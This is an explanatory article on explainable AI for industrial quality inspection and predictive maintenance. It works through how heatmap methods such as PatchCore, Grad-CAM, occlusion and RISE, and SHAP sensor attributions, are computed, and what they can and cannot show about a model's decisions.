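# Explainable AI in industrial quality inspection and predictive maintenance: what explanations can and cannot guarantee

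## How factories use AI for inspection and maintenance, and where explanations enter

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is a family of methods for showing people what an AI model's output depends on. Manufacturers use it mainly in visual quality inspection, where a model identifies defective products from camera images, and in predictive maintenance, where a model uses sensor readings to warn staff before a machine breaks down. Many of these models are neural networks with millions of adjustable numbers, and nobody can tell how a model reached its output by reading those numbers. Developers therefore sometimes show an explanation next to the prediction, usually a heatmap (an overlay that colours regions of the image by a score) or a ranking of the sensors.

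It is hard to tell how common explanations are on real production lines, because the reviews cited here count publications rather than factories. Hoffmann and Reich (2023), in *A Systematic Literature Review on Artificial Intelligence and Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed 143 papers on visual quality assurance and found that papers with explanation methods were the rarest kind. For maintenance, Cummins, Sommers and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable Predictive Maintenance*, collected 102 case studies that included an explanation or an interpretable model, and found that the yearly number was rising.

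### A circuit board at an inspection station

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which workers at a Siemens factory in Zug, Switzerland, performed a copy of one of the factory's inspection jobs. Each worker sees a photograph of a printed circuit board and a reference image of a faultless one. They also see a model's quality score for the board, from 0 (almost certainly defective) to 100 (almost certainly faultless). A score below 90 means that a defect is more likely, and the workers know that the model can be wrong. Some workers also get a heatmap that marks where the board differs from a faultless one, such as a missing or wrong component. All workers have about ten seconds to approve or reject each board.

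The worker sees the heatmap after the score is computed and before deciding what to do. The heatmap does not change the score, so it can improve the outcome only if it leads the worker to act differently.

Engineers build the model at such a station in one of two ways. They can train a classifier on many images that people have labelled as good or defective, often with the type of defect. A classifier can identify the type of defect, but it needs plenty of examples of each, and a well-run line produces few. It also has no class for a defect that nobody has labelled. Or they can train an anomaly detector on images of good parts only. Its score measures how much a new image differs from those images, so in principle it can catch new kinds of defect, but a speck of dust or a change in the lighting can also raise the score.

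Heatmaps from classifiers and anomaly detectors can look identical on the screen but mean different things. A classifier's heatmap shows which regions counted towards the label "defective". An anomaly detector's is usually an anomaly map, which shows how far each region differs from defect-free examples.

### Missed defects, false alarms and the threshold

The station passes or rejects a board by comparing its score with a cutoff, and the choice of cutoff determines which mistakes the station makes. If the factory in Zug raised its cutoff from 90 to 95, more boards would score below it and pass. The station would then miss more defects but reject fewer good boards (false alarms). Lowering the cutoff would have the opposite effect. If the scores of good and defective boards overlap, no cutoff eliminates both kinds of error.

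The images in the experiment showed 172 good boards and 28 defective ones. At the cutoff of 90, the model alone had a defect detection rate, the share of defective boards it caught, of 92.9%. Its balanced accuracy, the average of that rate and the share of good boards it passed, was 95.6%. These percentages correspond to two missed defects among the 28 defective boards and three false alarms among the 172 good ones. Plain accuracy would be a poor guide here, because a model that approved every board would score 86% without catching a single defect. Its balanced accuracy would be 50%, no better than guessing.

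Senoner and colleagues treat a missed defect as the worse mistake, since a false alarm wastes one good board while a missed defect reaches later stages or the customer, which favors a strict cutoff. But defects were far more common in the experiment than in the workers' normal work, and when defects are rarer, a larger share of the flagged boards are good. Suppose only one board in a thousand is defective and the model's error rates stay the same. Out of 100,000 boards, it would flag about 93 of the 100 defective ones and some 1,740 good ones, so only about one flagged board in twenty would be defective. An inspector checking the flagged boards would mostly see heatmaps of good ones, and would need the explanation mainly to tell when the model is wrong.

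### A compressor under condition monitoring

Metro do Porto trains in Portugal carry an air production unit on the roof. This compressor supplies, among other things, the suspension that keeps the carriage level regardless of passenger numbers. It has no backup, so when it fails the train must leave service. *A Benchmark dataset for predictive maintenance* (Veloso, Gama and colleagues, 2022) presents half a year of readings from one such unit. They cover pressures, oil temperature, motor current and on/off control signals, recorded once a second and sent to a server every five minutes. The almost 11 million data points include three failures (two air leaks and one oil leak).

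The model that watches these readings can be an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it. Pashami, Nowaczyk and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable Predictive Maintenance*, describe one that engineers trained only on normal running, which makes it the counterpart of the anomaly detector at the inspection station. It rebuilds familiar readings well and unfamiliar ones badly. The score is the average squared gap between the two:

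re = (1/n) × Σ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²

Here n is the number of input features, xᵢ is the value of feature i, and x̂ᵢ is the network's reconstruction of that value. The system raises an alarm when the reconstruction error re exceeds a threshold.

The explanation comes from a second program, which runs alongside the first and learns simple rules that predict the error from the same readings. Two of the rules use a feature that rises as the compressor loses oil. One predicts an error of about 43 when the feature exceeds 2,187, and the other predicts about 219 when it exceeds 2,258. An engineer who receives the relevant rule with the alarm has a reason to check the oil first and some idea of how serious the problem is.

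Somebody then has to decide whether to take the train out of service. The metro company asked for a warning at least two hours before the train becomes unusable, so that staff can take it off the tracks safely. The existing warning on the driver's panel comes on only after the pressure drops below 7 bars. *Interpretable Rules for Online Failure Prediction* (2025) cites maintenance reports of an air leak on 4 June 2022 that began at 10:19 and triggered the panel signal at 11:26. The driver got no warning signal for the oil leak, and the compressor was severely damaged.

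Setting a threshold is also difficult for maintenance alarms, which must come early enough to act on. A threshold low enough to give that warning will also respond to unusual but harmless operation. The evaluation that Veloso and colleagues propose adds up missed failures and false alarms, counting them equally. A maintenance manager probably would not, since a wrecked compressor costs far more than an unnecessary check.

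### Alarm, fault class and remaining useful life

Maintenance engineers distinguish between anomalies, faults and failures. Pashami and colleagues define an anomaly as any significant deviation from normal, a fault as a deviation outside what the equipment's specification permits, and a failure as a fault that permanently disrupts the system's function. A train on an unusual route may produce anomalies all day without having a fault. Maintenance models accordingly give one of three outputs.

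An anomaly alarm, as in Porto, means only that the readings are unusual. Anomaly detection needs no examples of failure, which makes it especially attractive in plants where failures are rare.

A fault class names the problem, such as "air leak" or "oil leak", which points towards the repair. To learn these classes, a model needs labelled failures. *An Explainable Machine Learning Framework for Railway Predictive Maintenance using Data Streams* (2025) obtained them from the Porto data by labelling the two hours before each failure as failure, to test whether a model could predict it in advance. The resulting 606,424 samples surround only three failures, so a model could do well on them by picking up some peculiarity of those few days.

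Maintenance planners would most like to know the remaining useful life (RUL) of a machine or part, which is the predicted time or number of operating cycles before it fails. In the steel mills of ArcelorMittal Poland, which Pashami and colleagues also describe, staff replace the rolls that flatten the steel after a fixed distance or time, more than once a day for each pair. A trustworthy RUL estimate would let them run each pair until it wore out. Checking an estimate is slow because someone has to wait for the part to wear out or fail, and a plant that replaces parts early never learns how long they would have lasted.

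### The public test data

Companies seldom publish their production data, so most research on explanations uses a few public datasets.

The WM-811K dataset contains 811,457 maps of silicon wafers from real chip production. Each map shows which chips passed their electrical test and which failed. Experts labelled about a fifth of the maps with one of eight failure patterns, such as a scratch or a ring at the edge, or as having no pattern. Researchers use the labelled maps to train classifiers.

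MVTec AD contains photographs of 15 kinds of objects and surfaces, from screws and bottles to leather and wood. The training images are all defect-free, while the test images include both good and defective examples. The dataset also includes the outline of each defect, so researchers can check whether a heatmap falls on the defect.

NASA's C-MAPSS dataset contains simulated sensor histories of aircraft turbofan engines. The training histories run until the engine fails, while the test histories stop earlier and the model must predict how many cycles remain before failure.

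The AI4I 2020 dataset has 10,000 synthetic records of a milling machine, with temperatures, rotational speed, torque and tool wear. Most of its failures were generated by predefined rules. For example, one type occurs when the process and air temperatures are close together and the tool is turning slowly. Researchers therefore know what caused these failures and can compare an explanation with the known cause.

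### Kinds of explanation and their readers

The rules in Porto are a post-hoc explanation, which means that a separate procedure produces them after the model has been trained to account for its predictions. The autoencoder raises the alarm. The rules only approximate its error, though they are easy to mistake for the detector itself. Where the approximation is poor, a clear rule can have little to do with why the alarm went off. An inherently interpretable model, such as a short rule list or a small decision tree, avoids this gap because a person can follow its actual calculation. The Porto rules would be such a model if the plant used them to raise the alarm. The usual objection is that models this simple predict less well on complicated data. Pashami and colleagues think that the maintenance field has made too few fair comparisons to settle the matter.

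Explanations also differ in scope. The one rule that fired at 10:30 this morning is a local explanation, which covers a single prediction, while the whole set of rules is a global explanation, which describes how the model behaves in general. A heatmap on one board is local, and even a thousand sensible heatmaps do not show how the model will handle the next batch of boards from a new supplier. SHAP, which gives each sensor a share of a prediction, was by far the most used method in the survey by Cummins and colleagues, partly because it can provide both local and global explanations.

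An explanation is faithful to the extent that it reflects what the model's output depends on, and plausible to the extent that it looks right to a person. A heatmap that highlights a cracked solder joint is plausible because an inspector would look there too. But it may not be faithful, since the inspector can't tell from the heatmap whether the model's score came from the crack or from a shadow elsewhere on the board. For this reason, *Explainable AI for Visual Inspection* (2025), a review of 75 studies, rates methods separately on fidelity to the model and localisation of the defect.

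The most important quality of an explanation depends on who is reading it. An inspector with ten seconds to decide needs to know whether the board is really defective and where to look. A maintenance engineer needs to know which component is at fault, how urgent the repair is and what else a delay might harm. The model's developer needs to know whether the model relies on relevant features or on accidental patterns in the training data. A safety assessor needs to know how the system can fail dangerously and what evidence there is that it will not.

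Siemens' *The rise of industrial explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2023) reports broadly similar differences from 36 interviews. Developers valued explanations for debugging and testing, domain experts cared about the overall logic, and service technicians asked about the model's uncertainty and the root causes of alarms. The interviewees disagreed about certification. One thought nobody needs to understand the AI to certify a unit, while many others expected explanations to help. Siemens sells industrial AI, and its sample leaned towards people who build it, with eleven data scientists but only two service technicians and one domain expert. The study is therefore stronger evidence about what developers want than about what shop-floor staff need.

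### Four claims behind the word "guarantee"

When a supplier says that explanations make an AI system trustworthy, the promise may cover any of four claims:

1. The explanation is true of the model.
2. The model is right about the part or the machine.
3. The person decides better with the explanation than without it.
4. The plant's remaining risk is acceptable.

Each of these claims needs its own evidence, because support for one does not establish the others. To test an explanation, researchers can change the inputs it ranks highest and measure how the model's output changes. To test the model, they compare its predictions with known defects and failures. Showing that explanations improve decisions requires an experiment in which some people work with the explanation and others without it. Remaining risk has to be assessed for the whole installation, including any safety function (a protective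 action, such as an automatic shutdown, that must work with a stated reliability when needed).

A heatmap can fall mostly on real defects even when the detector also relies on irrelevant detail. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, tested a simple detector that compares a new image, pixel by pixel, with images of good parts. It averaged an F1 score of 0.92 on five MVTec AD categories. (F1 combines the share of defects caught with the share of flagged items that are truly defective, and 1 is perfect.) Heatmaps of its decisions lay largely on the real defects. But when the researchers also split the explanation by spatial frequency (how finely the image detail varies), they found that a considerable part of the detector's anomaly score came from very fine detail unrelated to any defect.

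They then changed the software that shrinks the photographs before the model receives them, replacing a crude method with a better one that smooths away fine detail. The products had not changed, and image quality had if anything improved, but the share of defects missed rose from 4% to 26%. The explanation had correctly shown that the model relied on fine detail, and the model's scores fell when that detail disappeared. Blurring the images before they reached the model brought the F1 score after the change back up from 0.80 to 0.93. The explanation was therefore useful to a developer who knew how to act on it, but an inspector looking at the ordinary heatmap would have had little reason for concern. The change was simulated and the detector was basic, although PatchCore, a much more sophisticated detector, also dropped from 0.92 to 0.85.

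The same problem can arise in maintenance. Pashami and colleagues give the example of a plant whose recorded faults all happened in winter. A model trained on those records may rely on the outdoor temperature. A ranking that puts temperature first would then describe the model accurately, but the model would miss the same fault in July. They also point out that an explanation may propose a change, such as a different operating setting, that raises the predicted RUL without slowing the machine's wear. Such advice is useless at best and may well do harm.

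## How heatmaps for visual inspection are calculated

An anomaly detector usually computes its heatmap as a step toward its anomaly score, so both come from the same numbers. A classifier does not compute such a map, so developers need a separate procedure to draw one. An odd red patch on an anomaly detector's heatmap generally means that the detector measured something odd there. If a classifier's heatmap looks wrong, the cause may be either the classifier or the procedure that drew the map.

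### Structural similarity and reconstruction error

The simplest anomaly map comes from subtracting a photograph of a good part from one of the part under inspection and colouring each pixel by the squared difference. This works only if every part lies in the same position under the same light. An autoencoder, a type of neural network, removes the need for a matching photograph. After training only on images of good parts, it tends to reconstruct a defective part without the defect, and the map shows the difference between the photograph and its reconstruction.

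Bergmann, Löwe and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Unsupervised Defect Segmentation by Applying Structural Similarity To Autoencoders*, found two weaknesses in pixel-by-pixel differences. The reconstruction places edges slightly wrong, which draws bright lines along the edges of faultless areas. And a cut in a fabric may be nearly the same grey as the fabric around it, so it hardly shows. They compared small windows of the two images instead, using a measure known as structural similarity (SSIM):

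SSIM = [(2μ₁μ₂ + 0.01)(2σ₁₂ + 0.03)] / [(μ₁² + μ₂² + 0.01)(σ₁² + σ₂² + 0.03)]

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the average brightness of the two windows, σ₁² and σ₂² are their variances (how much the brightness varies within each), and σ₁₂ is their covariance, which is high when both windows are light and dark in the same places. The small constants keep the fraction stable. Identical windows score 1, and the map colours the places where the value is low.

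A pixel-by-pixel difference map can look the same for a change in lighting and a reversed pattern, but the structural similarity index (SSIM) distinguishes them. If a checkerboard with squares of brightness 0 and 0.5 is lit more strongly, so that the squares become 0.5 and 1, every pixel changes by 0.5. Every pixel also changes by 0.5 if a checkerboard with squares of 0.25 and 0.75 is replaced by its negative. SSIM is 0.61 for the change in lighting and −0.61 for the reversed pattern.

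On images of nanofibre material, Bergmann and colleagues kept the network's architecture but switched to SSIM for both training the network and calculating the map. The area under the curve for separating defective pixels from good ones (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) rose from 0.688 to 0.966. Each image took 3.61 seconds on a graphics processor because the program rebuilt it in many overlapping pieces. The program also deleted marked regions only a few pixels wide, which removes noise but could also remove a very small defect. The approach assumes that the network cannot rebuild defects, since any it does rebuild disappear from the map.

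How closely such a map is tied to the verdict depends on how the detector turns the map into a score. If the score is the average squared error, as in the compressor formula, each pixel contributes exactly its value divided by the number of pixels. But averaging dilutes small defects. In an image of 128 × 128 pixels (16,384 in total), a defect of 10 × 10 pixels with a squared error of 0.25 at each pixel adds only 0.0015 to the average, less than a harmless squared error of 0.002 at every pixel would add. An inspector could therefore see a bright defect on the map of a part that the detector had passed.

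### PatchCore

PatchCore, which Roth, Pemula and colleagues (2021) presented in *Towards Total Recall in Industrial Anomaly Detection*, lets a single small region decide. It works in five steps:

1. The software passes images of good parts through a network that somebody has already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. The network needs no further training on the factory's own images.
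2. From the network's middle layers it takes a list of numbers for each small patch of the image and averages it with those of the neighbouring patches.
3. It stores these lists in a memory bank and thins the bank out, keeping a selection that leaves no discarded patch far from a stored one.
4. For a new image it computes the same lists and measures the distance from each patch to the nearest one in the bank.
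5. The largest distance becomes the basis of the image's score, and all the distances, put back in their places, form the map.

Suppose an image has four patches with distances of 0.2, 0.3, 0.2 and 2.1, and the threshold is 1.0. If the score is the largest distance, it is 2.1 and the station rejects the part. If the fourth patch had measured 0.3, the score would have been 0.3 and the part would have passed. The hot patch on the map therefore shows exactly what caused the rejection, and there is no need to test whether the map reflects the calculation.

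Roth and colleagues calculate a part's score by multiplying the largest distance by a factor below 1, which is higher when the nearest stored patch is unusual. With three stored patches equally far from the suspect one, the factor is 2/3 and the score falls from 2.1 to 1.4. If the largest distance were 1.3, the score would be 0.87, and the part would pass even though its map exceeded the threshold of 1.0. *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (2026) drops this factor and uses each patch's average distance to its nine nearest stored patches, so the peak of the raw map again equals the score.

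The software changes the raw map before displaying it. That implementation cuts an image of 224 × 224 pixels into 784 patches, in a 28 × 28 grid. According to *Continual Visual Anomaly Detection on the Edge* (2026), which benchmarks detectors for small on-site computers, the software usually then enlarges the grid to the size of the image by interpolation and smooths it. On this grid, with the usual settings, a lone patch scoring 2.1 among neighbours at 0.2 would peak at only about 0.9 after both steps. With a threshold of 1.0, the part would fail even though no point on its displayed map reached 1.0. A real defect seldom raises the score of just one patch, because neighbouring patches share pixels, but enlarging and smoothing still lower the peaks of small defects.

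The size of the memory bank affects how much time and computer memory the method needs. A typical set of 200 to 300 good images yields about 200,000 patches. When Roth and colleagues kept only 1% of the patches, the time per image fell from 0.6 to 0.17 seconds, and accuracy hardly changed. *Mahalanobis PatchCore* (2026) builds the bank from a stream of images for cases where the full set would not fit comfortably in the computer's memory. Both versions store entries from real patches rather than averages, so software could in principle show an inspector the nearest good patch beside the suspicious one.

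On the 1,725 test images of MVTec AD, a version that kept 25% of the patches made 42 errors: 19 false alarms and 23 missed defects. In many of the misses, the map marked the right place but the values were too low to trigger a rejection. One other defect was missed because it lay outside the area the map covers. The software shrinks each photograph to 256 × 256 pixels and keeps only the central 224 × 224, which discards nearly a quarter of the picture.

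The map shows only approximately where the anomaly is, even when it reproduces the score exactly. The numbers for a patch depend on pixels well outside it, because each layer of the network mixes in information from the surroundings. The distance also combines many learned features into one number, which is how irrelevant fine detail could affect the detectors that Kauffmann and colleagues tested.

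### Grad-CAM

For classifiers, the standard procedure comes from *Grad-CAM* (2016) and is short for gradient-weighted class activation mapping. It uses the feature maps in one of the network's last layers. Each feature map is a small grid that records how strongly some learned pattern is present at each place. Grad-CAM gives every feature map a weight and adds the maps up:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

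L = ReLU(Σ αₖAₖ)

In the first line, y is the model's score for a label such as "defective", Aₖ is the k-th feature map, and Z is the number of cells in that map. The derivative (gradient) measures how much the score would rise if the value in one cell rose slightly, and the weight αₖ is the average of this derivative over all cells. In the second line, ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and L is the heatmap.

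In a small example, two feature maps have 2 × 2 cells each. A₁ has a 4 at top left, A₂ has a 5 at top right, and all other cells are zero. With weights of 0.5 for A₁ and −0.2 for A₂, the weighted sum is 0.5 × 4 = 2 at top left and −0.2 × 5 = −1 at top right. ReLU sets the negative value to zero, so the heatmap shows 2 at top left and 0 everywhere else. The pattern at top right counted against "defective", but on the heatmap it looks the same as the two empty cells below. In the many networks that average each feature map and then take a weighted sum, the values before ReLU add up to the score, apart from a constant. Here they add up to 1, but the values on the heatmap add up to 2.

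Averaging the gradients can also put the colour in the wrong place. The weight of 0.5 could come from gradients of 0, 0, 0 and 2, in which case the score would respond to the first pattern only at the bottom right. Grad-CAM would still colour the top left, where the pattern is strong but a small change in it would not affect the score. This cannot happen in networks that simply average each feature map before the final sum, because their gradients are the same in every cell.

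The method needs access to the model's internals but takes little compute, since it requires only one forward and one backward pass through the network. *Explainable AI for Visual Inspection* therefore considers gradient methods fast enough for near real-time inspection, though their localisation is coarse. How coarse depends on the network. Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, applied Grad-CAM to classifiers of WM-811K wafer maps that had been shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels. In one classifier, Swin-Tiny, the last layer was a 2 × 2 grid, so each cell covered a quarter of the wafer. Enlarging and smoothing such a grid produces a blurred patch that cannot follow the shape of a scratch.

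Jia and colleagues also saw Grad-CAM fail outright. Some maps for ResNet18+CBAM were almost blank because few positive values remained after ReLU. More often, the maps showed nearly the same blob in the upper left corner for all nine classes of wafer. DenseNet121 had the same balanced accuracy of about 90%, but most of the blobs in its maps were in one of the lower corners. The researchers checked their code for obvious mistakes and found none. An engineer who saw only one of these maps, for a wafer whose defect happened to lie where the blob was, would have found it convincing.

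Several variants are meant to fix these weaknesses. *Network Knowledge Prior Guided Learning for Data-Efficient Surface Defect Detection* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists those used for surface defects. LayerCAM adds earlier layers, which have finer grids. Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM don't use gradients. Score-CAM weights each feature map by the score it produces, and Ablation-CAM switches feature maps off one at a time. Some researchers now use the heatmaps as rough defect outlines for training other models. Dong and colleagues also train a second classifier to keep its heatmaps close to those of the first, and report better accuracy and more concentrated maps. But if the first classifier relied on the background, the second could learn to do the same, and a more concentrated map would not reveal this.

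### Occlusion

Occlusion needs no access to the model's internals. In their review of methods, Senoner and colleagues describe how the program covers one part of the image with a grey square, runs the model again and records how the output changes. It then moves the square and repeats. If the score for "defective" is 0.90 and drops to 0.30 when the square covers a solder joint, the joint gets a value of 0.60. If covering a corner of the board changes the score to 0.88, the corner gets 0.02.

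The size of the square and the step it moves determine how many times the model must run and how detailed the map is. A 32-pixel square that moves 16 pixels at a time needs 169 runs to cover an image of 224 × 224 pixels, and halving the step raises this to 625. A smaller square gives a finer map, but it may cover too little of a defect to change the score. The method can also miss defects when an image contains more than one. If a board has two cracks and either is enough for a rejection, covering one leaves the score high, so neither crack gets much colour.

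A more basic problem is that the model has probably never seen a circuit board with a grey square on it, so the score may change because of the square itself. *Inpainting Insights* (Lindl, Chaves and Garreau, 2026) examines the effect of different fillings in LIME, a method related to occlusion. LIME divides the image into irregular segments, hides random combinations of them (typically in 1,000 altered images) and fits a simple linear model to the results. LIME fails when the fill colour is too close to what it hides, or when the outline of the hidden segment gives away its content. The paper tests eight rules for choosing the fill colour on a photograph of a sticking plaster, and none of the resulting explanations ranks the plaster as the most important segment.

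Lindl and colleagues then used an image-generating network to fill the gaps with realistic content. At first, the network rebuilt the rose hips that the researchers had meant to remove, using traces left at the edge of the gap. Hiding a margin of eight more pixels solved this, and the classifier's confidence dropped sharply. They worked with everyday photographs, but an inspection engineer also has to choose how to fill the gaps. A dark square over a dark pit hides very little, and a generated filling might redraw the crack it was supposed to remove.

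### RISE

RISE, short for randomized input sampling for explanation, hides many places at once. The program draws thousands of coarse random grids in which each cell is on or off, enlarges them to the size of the image with soft edges, and multiplies each with the image so that the "off" regions turn black. It runs the model on every masked image and averages the masks, weighting each by the model's confidence:

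S = (1/N) Σ f(x ⊙ Mᵢ) · Mᵢ

N is the number of masks, Mᵢ is one mask, x ⊙ Mᵢ is the masked image, and f is the model's confidence in the label. With only two masks, for example, one might show the left half of a part and the other the right half. If the model's confidence is 0.9 for the left half and 0.1 for the right, the heatmap values would be 0.45 and 0.05.

Jia and colleagues used 4,000 masks per image, so the model had to run 4,000 times for each image. At an assumed five milliseconds per run, that takes 20 seconds, twice the time a worker in Zug had for a whole board. They therefore treat RISE as a tool for checking a model offline. It did better than the faster methods in their main test of faithfulness. Their masks had 8 × 8 cells, so each cell is 32 pixels wide on a 256 × 256 pixel image, which is too coarse for a hairline crack.

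Like occlusion, RISE uses unrealistic images, since on average half of each picture is black. Because its masks are random, a second run gives a slightly different map. Irrelevant regions also score above zero, because every region is visible in about half of the masks and so collects about half of the average confidence. If no region has much more influence than the others, the raw map is nearly flat, and the remaining differences are mostly due to chance.

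### Attention rollout

Some newer classifiers are vision transformers, which divide the image into patches and pass information between them in each layer. Attention weights control how much information each patch takes from every other patch. An extra summary token collects information from the patches, and the classifier bases its decision on this token. Attention rollout estimates how much information from each patch ends up in the summary token.

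For each layer, attention rollout averages the attention matrices of all heads. It then averages the result with the identity matrix to account for the residual connection, which carries each token's earlier content forward. Finally, it multiplies the resulting matrices across all layers and uses the summary token's row for the heatmap.

The multiplication matters because patches also take information from each other. Suppose there are two layers and two patches, a and b. After the mixing in the first layer, the summary has kept 0.6 of its own content and taken 0.3 from a and 0.1 from b. Patch a is unchanged, while b is now half a and half b. In the second layer, the summary keeps 0.5 of its content and takes 0.1 from a and 0.4 from b. Patch a's total is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.45 and b's is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.25, so a has the higher total even though the last layer alone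 gives more weight to b.

Rollout needs the model's attention tables, but only one pass through the model and no gradients. Its resolution is the size of a patch. Jia and colleagues used it with ViT-Tiny, which divided the wafer maps into patches of 4 × 4 pixels, giving a 16 × 16 grid. Rollout does not suit every transformer. Jia and colleagues used Grad-CAM for Swin-Tiny because that model has no summary token and its attention stays within small windows.

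Its main weakness is that it ignores the label. A wafer with both a scratch and an edge ring gets the same map whether the engineer asks about "scratch" or "edge ring". The weights also measure only how much information moved, not how the network then used it, so a patch that counted strongly against the decision can be as bright as one that supported it. *xAI-CV* (Nguyen, Pham and Vo, 2025), a survey of explanation methods for images, reports the criticism that attention alone can mislead and describes a later method that combines it with gradients.

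### Location without a reason

All these methods assign numbers to locations in an image, not to properties of the image. A solder joint may be red on the heatmap because the model responded to a missing part, a shadow from the neighbouring component or a reflection on the solder, and all three would colour the same pixels. Nguyen and colleagues make the same point with a bird's beak, which a model may have recognised as a beak or just as a bright area. They also warn that blurred maps make it easy for people to read too much into them.

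Dong and colleagues warn that defect classifiers may rely on lighting or background texture. The most direct check is to change one property at a time. For example, an engineer can move the lamp and photograph the same joint again. If the score drops as the reflection weakens, the reflection was at least part of the cause. The heatmap helps the engineer choose where to run this experiment on the model.

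Missing components are an especially awkward case because the defect is an absence. Comparison with a good image works well, since a capacitor looks very different from the bare board in its place. An autoencoder may reconstruct the missing capacitor, so that its outline appears on the heatmap. PatchCore could have more trouble because it compares each patch with stored patches from anywhere on the good parts, which means the factory doesn't have to align the images. If the empty site looks like ordinary bare board, some stored patches will match it closely and the distance will stay small, unless exposed solder pads or other surroundings make the site look different.

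Heatmaps can fail to explain a correct classification when the defect is a missing component. Suppose a classifier scores a board as "good" largely because it detects the capacitor. Without the capacitor, the "good" score falls and the classifier outputs "defective" without detecting any positive evidence of a defect. A Grad-CAM map for "defective" may therefore be blank or highlight something incidental. Occlusion has a similar difficulty, since covering an empty site does not restore the component. The workers at Siemens had a reference image of a faultless board beside the heatmap, and for this kind of defect the reference image may be more informative.

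### How colour scaling makes a good part look suspicious

To display a heatmap, software converts its values into colours. The values are often min–max scaled, which means subtracting the map's smallest value from each one and dividing the result by the range, so that every map runs from 0 (blue) to 1 (red). Jia and colleagues scale their Grad-CAM maps this way.

In the PatchCore example, min–max scaling turns the defective part's distance of 2.1 into 1, which is shown in red. In a good part with distances of 0.2, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.25, the largest value also becomes 1 and gets the same red, although 0.3 is far below the threshold of 1.0. Every part scaled this way therefore has a red spot, including the many good boards that an inspector sees because of false alarms. A strong defect can also make another defect look weaker. Beside a patch at 2.1, a second defect at 1.1 gets a value of only 0.47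 and a middling colour, although it would be enough by itself to reject the part.

Scaling by the threshold is better because each colour then represents the same distance on every part. But Roth and colleagues scaled the maps of their misclassified images this way and still found that some exaggerated the background. A fixed scale also makes borderline cases hard to judge by eye, since scores of 0.95 and 1.05 look almost identical while one passes and the other fails. For those parts, the inspector needs to see the score and the threshold as numbers next to the map.

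## How sensor attributions explain a maintenance alarm

Maintenance models mostly work from sensor readings rather than pictures, so the explanation beside an alarm is usually a ranked list of sensors. Each sensor has an attribution, a number that shows how much it contributed to the prediction. For example, vibration might add 0.30 to the predicted failure risk and temperature 0.20. To compute these numbers, software estimates what the model would have predicted without a given reading. Most models cannot run with an input missing, so the software substitutes another value, and the choice of that value can change the whole list.

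### The Shapley calculation

SHAP borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a group's winnings among its players. The sensors are the players, and the winnings are the change in the prediction. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, give the formula as:

φᵢ = (1/M!) Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

M is the number of sensors, and the sum runs over all M! orders in which they could be added. S is the set of sensors that come before sensor i in a given order. v(S) is the model's prediction when the sensors in S have their actual readings and the others have substitute values.

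Suppose a model predicts a failure risk of 0.10 at the reference input, where vibration and temperature are both normal. High vibration alone gives a risk of 0.30, high temperature alone gives 0.20, and both together give 0.60. There are two possible orders:

- If vibration comes first, the risk rises from 0.10 to 0.30 and then to 0.60. Vibration gets 0.20 and temperature gets 0.30.
- If temperature comes first, the risk rises from 0.10 to 0.20 and then to 0.60. Temperature gets 0.10 and vibration gets 0.40.

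Averaging the two orders gives vibration 0.30 and temperature 0.20. These add up to 0.50, which is exactly the rise from 0.10 to 0.60.

The averages don't show that the two readings reinforce each other. Vibration alone adds 0.20 and temperature alone adds 0.10, and a further 0.20 appears only when both are high. SHAP divides that extra amount equally between them, but some extensions report it separately. One of these, the Shapley-Taylor index (covered in the survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey, 2026), would give vibration 0.20, temperature 0.10 and the pair 0.20. An engineer who knows that heat and vibration together signal a failing bearing would probably find this more useful.

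Calculating exact Shapley values takes four predictions for two sensors and more than a million for 20, and Sarpong and Commey consider it generally infeasible for more than 20. KernelSHAP therefore tests only a sample of the sensor combinations and fits a weighted linear regression to the results. It works with any model, but its estimates depend on the sample. TreeSHAP is exact and much faster, but it works only with models built from decision trees.

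### Choosing the reference

Suppose the engineer instead compares the same machine with one that always runs hot, perhaps because it stands beside a furnace. The reference input has normal vibration and high temperature, and its predicted risk is 0.20. Replacing the actual temperature with the reference temperature doesn't change the prediction, so temperature gets an attribution of 0. Vibration accounts for the whole rise from 0.20 to 0.60 and gets 0.40.

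The alarm and the model are the same, but temperature no longer appears in the explanation. Both lists are correct. A fleet manager comparing machines may want the first, which explains why this machine is at higher risk than a normal one. A technician who knows that this machine always runs hot may want the second, which explains why it is at higher risk than a healthy machine that runs equally hot.

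In practice, software often averages over many reference inputs, such as a sample of the training data. For a linear model whose sensors the software varies independently, Chen and colleagues show that the result is simple:

φᵢ = βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ)

βᵢ is the model's weight for sensor i, xᵢ is the reading and μᵢ is the average reading in the reference data. If the risk rises by 0.01 per degree and a bearing is at 80 °C, temperature gets 0.20 when the average is 60 °C. If the reference data come only from summer and average 75 °C, it gets 0.05. An average can also describe a machine that does not exist. If half of a fleet idles at 40 °C and the other half works at 80 °C, no machine runs at the average of 60 °C.

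### Correlated sensors

Plants often have several sensors that measure nearly the same thing. Suppose sensor B duplicates sensor A, the model uses only A, and the predicted risk rises from 0.10 to 0.60. Two versions of SHAP divide this rise differently between A and B.

Interventional SHAP replaces a reading independently of the other sensors' readings. Replacing B never changes the prediction, so A gets 0.50 and B gets 0. This version measures how the model's output would change if an input were set to its reference value.

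Conditional SHAP, which Chen and colleagues call observational, replaces missing readings with values that fit the known ones. Knowing B means knowing A, so either sensor alone raises the expected prediction to 0.60. Whichever sensor comes first in the order gets the full 0.50 increase, so each averages 0.25. This version measures how learning a reading changes the expected prediction.

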